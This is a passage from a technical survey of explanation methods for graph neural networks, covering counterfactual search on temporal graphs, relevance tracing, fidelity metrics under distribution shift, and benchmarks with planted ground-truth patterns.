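In *Greedy and CoDy*, Qu, Gomm and Färber (2024) look for a small set of past events whose deletion changes the prediction, much as CF-GNNExplainer does with the edges of a static graph. Their main method, CoDy, also uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it starts from the full history and deletes further events at each step. It considers 64 recent events near the predicted interaction and tries up to 300 combinations. If none of these changes the prediction, it returns the one that came closest to doing so.

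The search needs a rule for choosing which event to try next. One rule starts with events that are close in the graph and recent. Another ranks the candidates by their occlusion scores. Qu and colleagues call this second rule "local gradient", although it doesn't compute a gradient. The table shows how often each method changed a TGN's prediction. The first number in each pair is for predictions that were originally correct, and the second is for those that were originally wrong.

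| Method | UCI-Messages | UCI-Forums | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDy, close and recent events first | 20%, 41% | 44%, 36% | 18%, 53% |
| CoDy, occlusion order | 17%, 42% | 40%, 41% | 16%, 54% |
| CoDy, random order | 11%, 36% | 32%, 31% | 14%, 43% |
| T-GNNExplainer | 10%, 25% | 5%, 28% | 5%, 22% |

Even the best version left most correct predictions unchanged. Perhaps no small set of deletions would change them, or the search may have missed one. T-GNNExplainer's low figures are unsurprising because its explanations are meant to preserve the prediction. They preserved 82%, 57% and 90% of the correct predictions on the three datasets, compared with 72%, 69% and 91% for the first version of CoDy.

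The corresponding figures for wrong predictions are not very informative. Even a simpler greedy search that tried events in random order preserved 93% to 99% of the wrong predictions. If all the tested links really occurred, every wrong prediction is "no link", which a model with almost no events left probably predicts anyway.

TemGX, the method of *Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference*, replaces most of the search with a formula. It estimates each event's influence from its position in the graph and its age, selects a subgraph to remove, and then checks whether the prediction changes. It needs no trained navigator, but it assumes that influence fades with time. That assumption fails in the four-event example, where the day-2 event mattered far more than the day-5 event.

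### Counterfactuals with a chosen outcome

When a model chooses among hundreds of possible outcomes, its prediction can change to any of the others. Yu and Ha (2026), in *From Explanations to Interventions*, ask what would have to be different in the past for the model to choose a particular outcome B instead of A. In one test, they deleted the events that supported A without considering B. When the prediction changed, the new choice was the model's original second choice in 44.3% of cases, its fifth choice in 3.6%, and its tenth choice in 1.4%.

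Deletion alone is often not enough to reach B, so Yu and Ha also allow inserting an event, moving it to another time, or changing one of the nodes it connects. The table shows how often a simple search for such edits succeeded, averaged over four datasets.

| Original rank of the requested outcome | One deletion | One edit of any kind | Up to two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.3% | 43.5% | 49.9% |
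| 5 | 2.6% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5.9% | 9.2% |

Allowing every kind of edit creates too many candidates to test. Yu and Ha narrow them down with two predictors that record which rules and past events contributed to each outcome's score. The method looks for events that support A or count against B, and for rules that would support B if one more event had occurred. It turns these into at most 32 edits, reruns the unchanged predictor on each edited history, and then combines the most promising edits in pairs. An edit succeeds only if the predictor ranks B first on the edited history.

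This method succeeded in 22% to 68% of cases on the four event-stream datasets, compared with 8% to 34% when the candidate edits ignored the record. On two datasets of political events, it succeeded in 75% and 91% of cases, compared with 15% and 8%.

In one example, a model predicted that a student on an online course would open item 5993 next, and Yu and Ha wanted to change the prediction to item 6659. Deleting one earlier interaction was enough, because it had supported item 5993 and counted against item 6659. The deletion lowered the logit for item 5993 from 4.46 to 3.12 and raised the logit for item 6659 from 2.13 to 3.57.

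An event's timing alone can also change a prediction. A model of political events ranked Benjamin Netanyahu ninth among the people Egypt's president might consult on 28 September 2018. Moving Netanyahu's stated intention to meet the president from 24 to 27 September raised Netanyahu to first, but moving it to the 25th or 26th left him ninth. Deleting the event could not have revealed this dependence on the exact day.

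These results show that the predictor responds to an edit, but they don't show that the edited history is plausible. When Yu and Ha allowed only connections that had occurred before, just 32.5% of the successful edits remained. The method also needs a predictor that records its rules in a usable form, and a TGN does not do this.

Yu and Ha then tested some edits in a medical simulator instead of the predictor. Their model proposed a treatment and a time to give it for each of six simulated casualties who had died without treatment. Five survived when the simulator applied the treatment. This is a stronger check than rerunning the same predictor, but six cases are too few to show that the proposed times are better than treating the injury early.

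### Tracing relevance through memory

Xiong and colleagues trace the prediction backwards through the model instead of deleting events. Schnake and colleagues' walk-based method does the same for static graphs. An event's score is the share of the prediction that passes through the two messages it created, plus whatever reaches it directly in the final step. Because the tracing continues through every memory update, an old event's score can include its effect on later events.

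The first test simulates an infection among 500 people who meet in pairs. The chance of transmission at a meeting is 0.1 if both wear masks and 0.9 otherwise. A model predicts who is infected, and a good explanation should include the whole chain of meetings from an initial case to the infected person. The second test uses a random graph that contains house patterns, and a house counts as an attack only if all its edges appear within seven time steps.

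| Method | Infection chain found | Share of selected events in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, whole model | 0.844 | 0.874 |
| Relevance, final step only | 0.104 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.352 | 0.714 |
| T-GNNExplainer | 0.055 | – |
| T-GNNExplainer, also perturbing memory | 0.021 | 0.265 |

The scores are averages over explanations of different sizes. The model in the attack test predicts from the memories alone, so methods that examine only the final step have nothing to analyze there.

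The first two rows are the best evidence that memory matters, since they use the same method with and without memory updates. T-GNNExplainer's result is harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues attribute its failure to ignoring memory, but a version that perturbed memory did no better on the infection task. They also started the search from other sets of events, which didn't help. Something else in the search must be causing the failure. Plain occlusion did much better than either version.

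Occlusion did about as well as relevance tracing on graphs with one attack. It tended to fail on graphs with several attacks, probably because the prediction changes little when one attack is removed and the others remain. Occlusion gives two interchangeable nitro groups a score of zero for the same reason.

The other obstacle is running time. The ICEWS18 dataset has 468,558 political events, and one run of the model takes about a minute. Occluding each event in turn would take about 325 days, compared with 20 minutes for relevance tracing. T-GNNExplainer takes about ten seconds because it considers only 25 events. On the small attack graphs, however, occlusion was faster, taking 1 second compared with 3.5 seconds for relevance tracing.

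On ICEWS18, removing the events that relevance tracing ranked highest lowered the model's output more than removing those chosen by any other method. But when the test instead added the top-ranked events to an empty history, a simple gradient method did slightly better, scoring 0.198 to relevance tracing's 0.173. Relevance tracing also requires full access to the model and a separate rule for each type of layer, while perturbation needs only the model's inputs and outputs. *On the Limit of Explaining Black-box Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Vu et al., 2022) examines what explanation methods can miss when they have only that access.

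### Event data with known causes

Real event streams don't record which events caused which. Rahman and Coon (2026), in *Generating Causal Temporal Interaction Graphs for Counterfactual Validation of Temporal Link Prediction*, generate streams in which the causes are known. Each pair of nodes gets random times at which it might interact. At each of these times, every other pair that has interacted recently has an influence between −1 and 1, and the interaction happens if the influences add up to zero or more.

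Suppose a recent A–B event has an influence of +0.6 on B–C, and a recent A–D event has one of −0.8. The sum is −0.2, so B–C doesn't happen. Without the A–D event, the sum is +0.6 and B–C happens. A counterfactual method that explains why B–C didn't happen should therefore find the A–D event.

Deleting a positive influence does not always change the outcome. If only the A–B event is recent, B–C happens, but it would also have happened with no recent events, because an empty sum is zero. A score of zero for A–B therefore correctly describes the effect of deleting it, even though the generator lists A–B as a cause. A fair test would need to work out the correct score for each event instead of relying on the list of causes.

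So far, Rahman and Coon have used their data to test predictors, not explanation methods. They trained models on streams generated from one set of causes and tested them on streams generated from another. TGN's performance fell further the more the two sets of causes differed, and it also fell when they shuffled the times of the test events. The performance of JODIE, an older model with node memory, hardly changed. But JODIE's average precision on the original test data was only 0.563, compared with 0.763 for TGN, so it may have learned too little for its performance to fall much. An explanation of JODIE's predictions could be faithful to the model and still miss the true causes.

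The generator could also separate what the model's prediction depends on from what an event changed in the simulated world, which deletion tends to conflate. All the perturbation methods above delete an event from the record and leave the other recorded events in place. But if B had never written to C on day 3, C might never have written to E on day 5. Running the generator again without the day-3 event would show which later events disappear and which new ones occur.

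## Predictions on graphs the model never saw

Deleting some of a molecule's bonds may leave something that is not a molecule, whereas a stream of messages still looks ordinary after one message is deleted. Suppose a model gives a compound a 0.95 probability of being toxic, but only 0.30 when an analyst keeps just the nitro group that an explanation highlights. Sufficiency fidelity is the difference, 0.65, which could have either of two causes. The nitro group may not be enough evidence by itself, or the model may rely on the group but respond unpredictably to a three-atom molecule because it saw none in training.

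Distribution shift can also cause errors in the methods that produce explanations. GNNExplainer, for example, may reject the right subgraph because the model makes a wrong prediction when given that subgraph alone.

### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar input

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (*GInX-Eval*, 2023) found signs of this problem in MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. They plotted the vector that a GIN computes for each whole graph in two dimensions. The explanations of toxic molecules lay nearer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones. The model classified these explanations as non-toxic, although they were valid toxic fragments.

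The plot alone doesn't prove that unfamiliarity was the cause, because the model might need more than the fragment, such as the carbon ring it is attached to. In a test that separates the two possibilities better, Amara and colleagues deliberately removed edges in the wrong order, starting with those outside the annotated correct explanation. If only lost evidence mattered, accuracy would hold steady until the removals reached the explanation. Instead it fell, both on MUTAG and on a synthetic dataset in which every graph contains either a house or a grid. When they trained the model further on the reduced graphs, accuracy stopped falling. The reduced graphs therefore still contained the evidence, but the original model had failed to use it on unfamiliar graphs.

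The size of the shift varies by dataset. *MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) compared a GCN's internal vector for each intact graph with its vector for the correct explanation alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.58 on BA-2Motifs and 0.78 on MUTAG, but 0.96 on Tree-Circles, where the task is to find nodes that belong to rings attached to a tree.

Ordinary fidelity scores can be badly misleading under such shifts. In tests by Amara and colleagues, randomly chosen edges had the best sufficiency score on BA-2Motifs. On graphs built from handwritten digits, the best score went to the correct explanation with its ranking reversed, so that the irrelevant edges came first.

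### Why the problem is worse on graphs than on images

Image researchers had the same worry about grey squares, and one response was ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An analyst removes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. If accuracy is low even though the network was trained on pictures with missing pixels, the removed pixels must have carried information.

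Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, describe two drawbacks of ROAR. It needs a new network for every explanation method, and the shape of the holes can reveal the image's class. If a method always cuts a dog-shaped hole out of pictures of dogs, the new network can learn to recognise the hole.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much random removal lowers the accuracy of ordinary models. Blanking 10% of the input cut one image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 42%, but a text classifier's only from 82% to 80%. For text, ordinary fidelity already ranked explanations almost perfectly.

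Covering part of an image doesn't change its dimensions, but keeping only a nitro group reduces an average MUTAG molecule from about 20 bonds to two. Removing an edge can also change a graph's class, as removing the beam does to the house. Soft masks create fractional edges, which the model wasn't trained on either.

### Retraining on reduced graphs

GInX-Eval adapts ROAR to graphs:

1. Run the explanation method on every graph and rank the edges.
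2. Delete the top 10% of edges from every training and test graph, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%.
3. At each level, continue training the original model on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is one minus this accuracy, so a high score means that the deleted edges carried information the model couldn't find elsewhere.

A second score, EdgeRank, rewards methods that put the most informative edges first:

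EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)], summed over t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

A 0.3 drop in accuracy adds 0.3 to this score if it occurs within the first 10% of edges, but only 0.15 if it occurs between 50% and 60%.

On the house-and-grid data, the GInX score worked as it should. Accuracy fell sharply once the correct edges were removed, but did not fall when the irrelevant edges were removed first.

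The main objection is that the retrained model is no longer the one being explained. Suppose the original model recognises toxic molecules by their nitro groups, and most of those molecules also share a distinctive ring. If the nitro groups are removed before retraining, the model can learn to use the ring instead. Its accuracy stays high, and the nitro groups look uninformative even though the original model depended on them. Amara and colleagues found much redundancy of this kind, and on MUTAG, a model retrained on graphs with half their edges removed at random still reached 85% accuracy.

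Di Mauro and colleagues showed that the kind of deletion can change ordinary fidelity scores, and it matters here too. When Amara and colleagues set edge weights to zero instead of deleting the edges, accuracy typically fell by hundredths rather than tenths. Retraining is also impossible for anyone who can only query a model, as *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* points out.

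Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discrepancies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, instead train one network from scratch on only the edges the explanation ranks most important and another on only those it ranks least important, then test both on intact graphs. A good explanation should give high accuracy in the first case and low accuracy in the second. Testing on intact graphs keeps the comparison fair across deletion levels and prevents the shape of the remaining edges from revealing the class.

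If a network trained on a few edges classifies intact graphs well, those edges must be predictive, but poor accuracy doesn't show that they are useless. The training may have failed, or the intact graphs may look too unlike the fragments. A result on MUTAG illustrates this mismatch between fragments and intact graphs. When Rezaei and colleagues kept very few bonds but all the atoms, accuracy was 65%. It dropped to 17% when they deleted the isolated atoms. That is far worse than guessing between two classes, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The network must have learned something from the fragments that misled it on whole molecules.

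They also retrained both a GIN and a GCN on edges that GradCAM, a gradient method, had selected for a GIN on BA-2Motifs. With 30% of the edges kept, the GCN was much more accurate than the GIN. Whether a set of edges looks predictive can thus depend on which network is retrained, which supports the objection to GInX-Eval.

### Removing smaller shares

*Towards Robust Fidelity* keeps the model unchanged and makes the altered graphs more like those it was trained on. Its deletion score removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁, instead of removing them all. Its sufficiency score keeps the whole explanation and retains each of the other edges with probability α₂. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary scores, while setting α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1 leaves the graph unchanged and makes both scores zero. The experiments set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9 and average over 50 random draws.

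In a graph with 100 edges, 10 of them in the explanation, the robust deletion score removes on average one explanation edge instead of all 10, and the robust sufficiency score keeps on average 81 of the other 90 edges instead of none.

The theory behind the method assumes that a model becomes less reliable as a graph moves away from typical ones:

P(model agrees with the best possible classifier) = (1 / (d + 1))^δ

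Here d is the number of edges by which the graph differs from the nearest typical graph, and δ sets how fast reliability falls as d grows. With δ = 0.1, the probability is 0.93 after the graph loses one edge, 0.79 after it loses 10, and 0.64 after it loses 90. The formula is an assumption, and a real model may fail abruptly when the graph loses one particular edge.

To test the scores, the paper takes correct explanations and damages them by known amounts, removing some of the correct edges and adding wrong ones. It then measures the rank correlation between each score and the number of edges that differ from the correct explanation. A perfect deletion score would have a correlation of −1, and a perfect sufficiency score would have +1.

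| Model and dataset | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, robust | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The robust scores were nearly perfect in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. In the eighth, a GIN on Tree-Grid, they ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards, as did the ordinary scores. The paper suggests that the GIN generalises poorly on that task. Random damage is also easier to detect than the errors of real methods, which may miss the same kind of edge every time.

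Removing so little makes the scores insensitive to backup substructures. Suppose either of two nitro groups, with two bonds each, is enough for the prediction, and the explanation correctly lists both. Ordinary deletion breaks both groups, so the explanation scores 1. With α₁ = 0.1, a draw breaks a given group with probability 0.19 and both with probability 0.036, so the expected score is 0.036. An explanation that lists only one group scores 0. The ranking is still right on average, but for about one molecule in six, none of the 50 draws would break both groups, and the two explanations would tie.

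The sufficiency score similarly penalises errors less. If the model needs a five-edge ring and the explanation misses it entirely, the ring still stays intact 59% of the time. Neither version of the scores penalises large explanations, so an explanation containing the whole graph gets a perfect sufficiency score from both.

### Preparing the model for missing parts

F-Fidelity combines random removal with some retraining. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model may be unreliable even after a small removal, and that removing a fixed share of a large explanation still removes a lot. They therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10% of their parts missing at random. The tests then remove 50% of the explanation, or 50% of everything else, but never more than 10% of the whole input. In the graph with 100 edges, they would remove five of the 10 explanation edges or 10 of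 the other 90.

The random removals don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak an explainer's choices. The same fine-tuned model can also be used to evaluate every method being compared. Evaluating two methods on a set of small photographs took 4,026 seconds, compared with 7,378 for ROAR.

With 10% of the input missing, fine-tuning raised the image classifier's accuracy from 42% to 73%, the same as on complete pictures. Zheng and colleagues then added increasing amounts of noise to explanations and checked whether each score ranked the noisier ones lower. For GradCAM on this classifier, the correlation between noise and the deletion score should have been −1. It was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. ROAR ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards, and only F-Fidelity tended to rank them correctly.

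F-Fidelity can also estimate how large an explanation should be, which users of GNNExplainer have to decide for themselves. As the explanation grows to include more of the top-ranked parts, the deletion score should rise until all the important ones are included, and eventually fall as unimportant parts dilute the selection. Zheng and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which the ranking is correct and the parts fall into a few tiers, with equal importance within each tier. On pictures of digits, the curves had roughly the predicted shape, with smoother turns.

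The fine-tuned copy is still a different model from the one that made the prediction. The more Zheng and colleagues removed during fine-tuning, the less often the copy agreed with the original. They chose 10% as a compromise.

They tested images, time series and text, but not graphs, where fine-tuning has an additional risk because it keeps the original label for every altered input. Removing 10% of the pixels rarely removes the object from a picture, but a graph can lose its class when a single edge is removed. On BA-2Motifs, removing two of about 25 edges at random deletes a house's beam 8% of the time. This usually leaves a ring, which fine-tuning would teach the model to call a house. The effect is probably small at this rate, but it grows with the share of edges removed.

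### Completing the graph before querying the model

The scores above evaluate finished explanations, whereas MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer act during the search for an explanation. Both embed a candidate subgraph in a fuller graph and run the model on the result, much as one might fill a missing patch of an image with realistic content.

MixupExplainer borrows the filler from another graph. To test a candidate explanation of molecule a, it picks another molecule b at random, removes b's own explanation, and joins what is left to the candidate with a few random edges. If the model still gives a's label, the candidate gets the credit. In terms of masks over edges, the mixed graph is

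λMₐ + (A_b − λM_b)

where Mₐ and M_b are the current explanations, A_b is b's adjacency matrix, and λ is a weight that is normally 1. The method works as an addition to GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. The table shows how similar the model's internal vectors were to those of intact graphs, and how well each method ranked the correct edges, measured by AUC.

| Dataset | Similarity, explanation alone | Similarity, mixed graph | GNNExplainer, without and with mixing | PGExplainer, without and with mixing |
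|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.66, 0.87 | 0.68, 0.92 |
| MUTAG | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.54, 0.61 | 0.84, 0.87 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.77 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.88, 0.89 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Zhang and colleagues report that gains in AUC accompany gains in similarity. The first three rows fit this pattern, but on BA-Shapes similarity rose sharply and GNNExplainer barely improved, although it had room to. Some large relative gains also start from a low base. On Tree-Grid, mixing improved GNNExplainer's AUC by 32%, from 0.38 to 0.50, but random scores would also achieve 0.50.

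Zhang and colleagues prove that mixing removes the shift completely if the explanation and the rest of the graph are independent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues object in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) that real graphs don't meet this condition. In a molecule, for instance, the atoms around a functional group affect which groups can attach there. The mixed graph also keeps the nodes of both originals, so on average it has twice as many as a normal graph.

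On BA-2Motifs, the method gave its best results with λ = 0.1. At that setting, the mixed graph contains a's explanation at a tenth of its strength and b's explanation almost intact. This is nearly the opposite of the graph described in the method's rationale, so the method may succeed on BA-2Motifs for another reason.

ProxyExplainer, the method of Chen and colleagues, generates a filler instead of borrowing one. It uses auto-encoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and rebuild it from the code. One auto-encoder rebuilds the candidate explanation. Another rebuilds the rest of the graph with some random variation, and the two parts together form a proxy graph. Training alternates between two goals:

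- The generator learns to make proxy graphs resemble the original graphs, by predicting which pairs of nodes have an edge.
- The explanation method learns to find a small subgraph whose proxy graphs still receive the original label.

This avoids joining unrelated molecules, but the loss treats every edge as independent, so it doesn't rule out an oxygen atom with five bonds. A generator that is too good could also give a candidate explanation credit for evidence it doesn't contain. If the candidate leaves out a house, the house is in the rest of the graph, and the second auto-encoder may rebuild it, so that the model predicts "house". The same problem occurred when a generative model painted three rose hips back into a photograph.

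### How the rankings of methods change

In tests by Amara and colleagues, GradCAM and occlusion had the highest ordinary sufficiency scores on four of six datasets. The ranking reversed under the GInX score. On most datasets, removing the edges chosen by gradient methods or occlusion did less damage than removing random edges. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did about as well as the correct explanation and also had high EdgeRank scores.

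Rezaei and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. GradCAM was relatively stable across their datasets and models, while GNNExplainer performed like random selection in most experiments. PGExplainer varied most: on BA-2Motifs, it found both patterns for a GCN but missed one for a GIN. When they added a third class of graphs with a triangle, PGExplainer did no better than random even for the GCN.

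Luo and colleagues ran the most recent comparison, in 2026, to test NICE. They scored methods by their agreement with annotated bonds, so the scoring itself involved no altered graphs.

| Test | Gradient methods | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sufficiency | GradCAM near the top on four of six datasets | Near the top on the other two |
| GInX-Eval | Mostly worse than random edges | Similar to random edges and to the correct explanation |
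| Retraining from scratch | GradCAM fairly stable | Similar to random edges |
| Agreement with annotated bonds | Fifth and sixth of ten | Eighth of ten |

The two retraining tests disagree less about GNNExplainer than they seem to. Both found it similar to random edges, which do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose the class depends on a ring of five edges. Deleting a random 30% of edges breaks the ring about 83% of the time, so random deletion does nearly as much damage as deleting the ring itself. Amara and colleagues found that random edges scored about as well as the correct explanation on every dataset where that explanation is known, except Benzene. Keeping a random 30% of edges preserves the whole ring only about 0.2% of the time, so random edges do badly when a network has to learn from them alone. A high GInX score is therefore weak evidence for a method unless random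 edges score clearly lower on the same data.

When the selected bonds were compared with annotated ones, GNNExplainer beat random selection on seven of the eight tasks, and PGExplainer came third overall. Correcting for distribution shift did not guarantee a better result. On the mutagenicity task, ProxyExplainer, which makes this correction, had an F1 score of 36, while PGExplainer, which queries the model on uncompleted graphs, scored 52. The F1 score combines the share of selected bonds that are correct with the share of correct bonds found.

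## Tests with known answers, and what perturbation cannot reveal

Scoring an explanation by its agreement with annotated bonds avoids distribution shift, but it assumes that the model bases its predictions on those bonds. Synthetic benchmarks rely on the same assumption when they treat the planted ground truth, the structure that determines each label, as the correct explanation.

### Scoring against a planted pattern

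A test on BA-2Motifs works as follows:

1. Attach a ring or a house to each random base graph and label the graph accordingly.
2. Train a GNN until it predicts the labels of new graphs accurately.
3. Run the explanation method on those graphs to get a score for every edge.
4. Check whether the edges of the ring or house have the highest scores.

The usual measure for the last step is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, point out that AUC scores are too high when the pattern is a small part of the graph. Suppose a receptive field contains 6 planted edges and 600 others, and a method ranks ten of the others first, followed by the six planted edges. Each planted edge outranks 590 of the 600 others, so the AUC is 0.98, but none of the top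 six edges is planted.

The table shows their results for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes and on Tree-Cycles, where the planted pattern is a ring of six nodes. Both patterns have six edges.

| Node being explained | AUC | Planted edges found in the top 6 | Planted edges found in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 | 65% | 98% |
| Upper corner of the square | 0.98 | 51% | 82% |
| Bottom corner of the square | 0.93 | 57% | 75% |
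| Ring | 0.71 | 52% | 97% |

Cutting the list off at six edges requires knowing that the pattern has six edges. A list of 20 edges includes more of the pattern, but at least 14 of them are wrong.

Himmelhuber and colleagues also ran the model on the selected edges alone. For the top nodes of houses, the predicted class changed in 66% of cases. Across BA-Shapes, it changed in 19% of cases for GNNExplainer and 18% for PGExplainer, both of which are supposed to preserve the prediction. The researchers recommend rejecting any explanation that fails this check and trying the next best one.

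### When the model uses other evidence

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised a more basic objection: a trained model may rely on evidence other than the planted pattern, or on only part of it. Both can happen with BA-2Motifs. A model can classify every graph correctly by detecting only houses and labelling all other graphs "ring". An explanation that highlights the ring would then get a perfect score, even though the model doesn't detect rings. A model might also recognise a house by its beam alone. An explanation that highlights only the beam would describe that model correctly but find just one of the six planted edges.

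Himmelhuber and colleagues found signs of this in a three-layer GCN trained on BA-Shapes. They gave the model different parts of the graph and measured its uncertainty about a node's class as entropy. If the house were the best explanation, the entropy should be lowest when the model is given exactly the house.

| Node being classified | House only | Whole receptive field | The node alone |
|---|---|---|---|
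| Top of a house | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Upper corner of the square | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| Bottom corner of the square | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.24 |

For the top node, the house was hardly better than the node alone. For the upper left corner, either the triangle or the square alone usually gave the right class with similarly low entropy, so the full house was larger than necessary. But these fragments are unfamiliar inputs, so the entropies may partly reflect distribution shift.

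*GNNInterpreter* (2022) provides more direct evidence. The method generates graphs that a GNN assigns to a given class. For some classes, these graphs did not match the planted pattern. To check whether the GNN was using partly correct features, the researchers gave it graphs with misleading patterns. The GNN misclassified many of them as "House-X".

No one can look up the true explanation of a trained model's prediction. *Zorro* (2021) compares the task to asking the model "what it was thinking about". Researchers have tried several ways around this:

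- Himmelhuber and colleagues propose testing many fragments around each node and treating the one with the lowest entropy as the correct explanation. This ties the answer to the particular model, but it favours methods such as GNNExplainer, which minimise nearly the same quantity.
- *BAGEL* (2022) injects a correlation that changes the model's behaviour and tests whether the explanation detects it.
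- Faber and colleagues ran experiments on three datasets of their own, called infection, community and saturation. In the infection task that He, Rafiey and colleagues used, a model can't ignore the route to the nearest infected node. It also has to rule out a nearer infection, which makes the healthy nodes evidence too.
- Matuszek and colleagues set the weights by hand, so they know exactly what their models detect. Trained models may work differently.

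Other benchmarks use more realistic graphs. Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) built one from real molecules, with tasks in which the reason for each label is known. Tortorella (2025) searches real molecular datasets for patterns that distinguish the classes, and offers 15 ready-made datasets and code to generate over 2,000 more. The search selects only patterns that standard GNNs can distinguish, which guarantees that a model could have learned the pattern but does not guarantee that it did.

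Planted answers are still useful evidence. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanation methods on three datasets, both against known answers and by whether their explanations were necessary and sufficient for the prediction. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated. This agreement may not extend to other models and measures. For a GCN on Tree-Cycles, one of the three datasets, ordinary fidelity was a poor guide to how much a correct explanation had been damaged.

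### Planted signals and cancer genes

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) combines planted signals with real patient data. It compares GNNExplainer with three methods that work from the model's internal computation: saliency (which uses the gradient of the output at the actual input), Integrated Gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which distributes the output backwards through the layers).

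The synthetic graphs represent networks of genes, with an activity level at each node. In the simplest task, one gene determines the label. Saliency ranked that gene first every time, GNNExplainer in 90% of cases, and the other two in 70%. But in a separate comparison of LRP variants, the GNN was only about 80% accurate on this task, and no variant ranked the right gene first in more than about a third of cases. The figures for the single-gene task are therefore not very stable.

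The other three tasks spread the signal over several genes, and the GNN classified every test graph correctly. The table shows the share of each method's total attribution that fell on the planted genes.

| Planted signal | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | LRP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central gene and its neighbours | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| A group of genes that are all more active | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
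| Activity that rises along a cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

In the second task, GNNExplainer always ranked a planted gene first but placed half of its attribution on genes that weren't planted. Higgins and colleagues suggest that it finds a subset of the planted genes that is enough to preserve the prediction. That can't be the whole reason, because that subset would still receive all the attribution. A more likely cause is that soft masks leave a little weight on many irrelevant nodes, and these weights add up.

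The objection by Faber and colleagues applies here too. If a whole group of genes becomes more active together, a model can identify the group from a few of its members, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show how many of those genes it used.

For the second part, Higgins and colleagues trained a GCN on gene activity in 1,222 breast cancer samples, using a network of known protein interactions. The GCN reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. They then used a ratio to measure how strongly each method concentrated its attributions around four well-known cancer genes. A ratio above 1 means these genes and their neighbours received more than their share of the attribution.

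The ratios were 4.4 to 11.2 for Integrated Gradients, about 2 for saliency, 1.6 to 2.9 for LRP, and below 0.3 for GNNExplainer. Around the gene BRCA1, GNNExplainer's average attribution rose with distance, from 0.005 for direct neighbours to 0.066 for genes four steps away.

The methods rank differently by AUC, which here measures how well each one ranks the genes in these neighbourhoods above all others. Saliency had an AUC of about 0.6, LRP and GNNExplainer about 0.4, and Integrated Gradients about 0.3. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than random, so Integrated Gradients gave very high scores to a few of the genes near the known ones and low scores to most of the others.

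Integrated Gradients also gave the four cancer genes themselves a score of exactly zero. Higgins and colleagues describe a calm centre surrounded by high attributions as a signature of disease genes. But Integrated Gradients gives zero to any input that equals its baseline, so the calm centre may come from how the data were encoded.

These results measure agreement with what biologists already know about cancer. The GCN may have reached its 89.7% in some other way, so the results don't establish which method best describes it. The study also includes only one perturbation method, so it can't support a general conclusion about perturbation.

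### Two models with the same responses

Even with better benchmarks, perturbation can't reveal some facts about a model, however an analyst processes the results. Vu and Thai proved this in 2023 in *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*. For a given type of perturbation, they constructed two models that produce the same output after every allowed change but compute it differently. A method that uses only the outputs must give both models the same explanation. If the correct explanations differ, the method is wrong about at least one of the models.

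Their first example is a square with nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order around it. A two-layer model has to output, at node 1, the largest positive value node 3 has had so far. Nodes 1 and 3 are at opposite corners, so the value can travel through node 2 or node 4.

Before a node sends a message, it subtracts a constant from its value and replaces any negative result with zero. A constant of 0 leaves positive values unchanged, while a constant of 100 blocks all values up to 100. The first model blocks node 4 and the second blocks node 2.

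Suppose node 3 has the value 7. In the first layer of both models, 7 reaches nodes 2 and 4. In the second layer of the first model, node 2 sends 7 to node 1, and node 4 sends nothing because 7 − 100 is negative. The second model does the reverse, so both models output 7.

Changing the features of nodes 2 and 4 doesn't help, because the second layer overwrites the values that node 1 receives from them in the first. Changing only features can therefore show that node 3 matters, but not which path its value takes. Deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 would show the path, because the first model's output would fall to 0 and the second's would stay at 7.

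Vu and Thai proved three theorems, each with its own pair of models.

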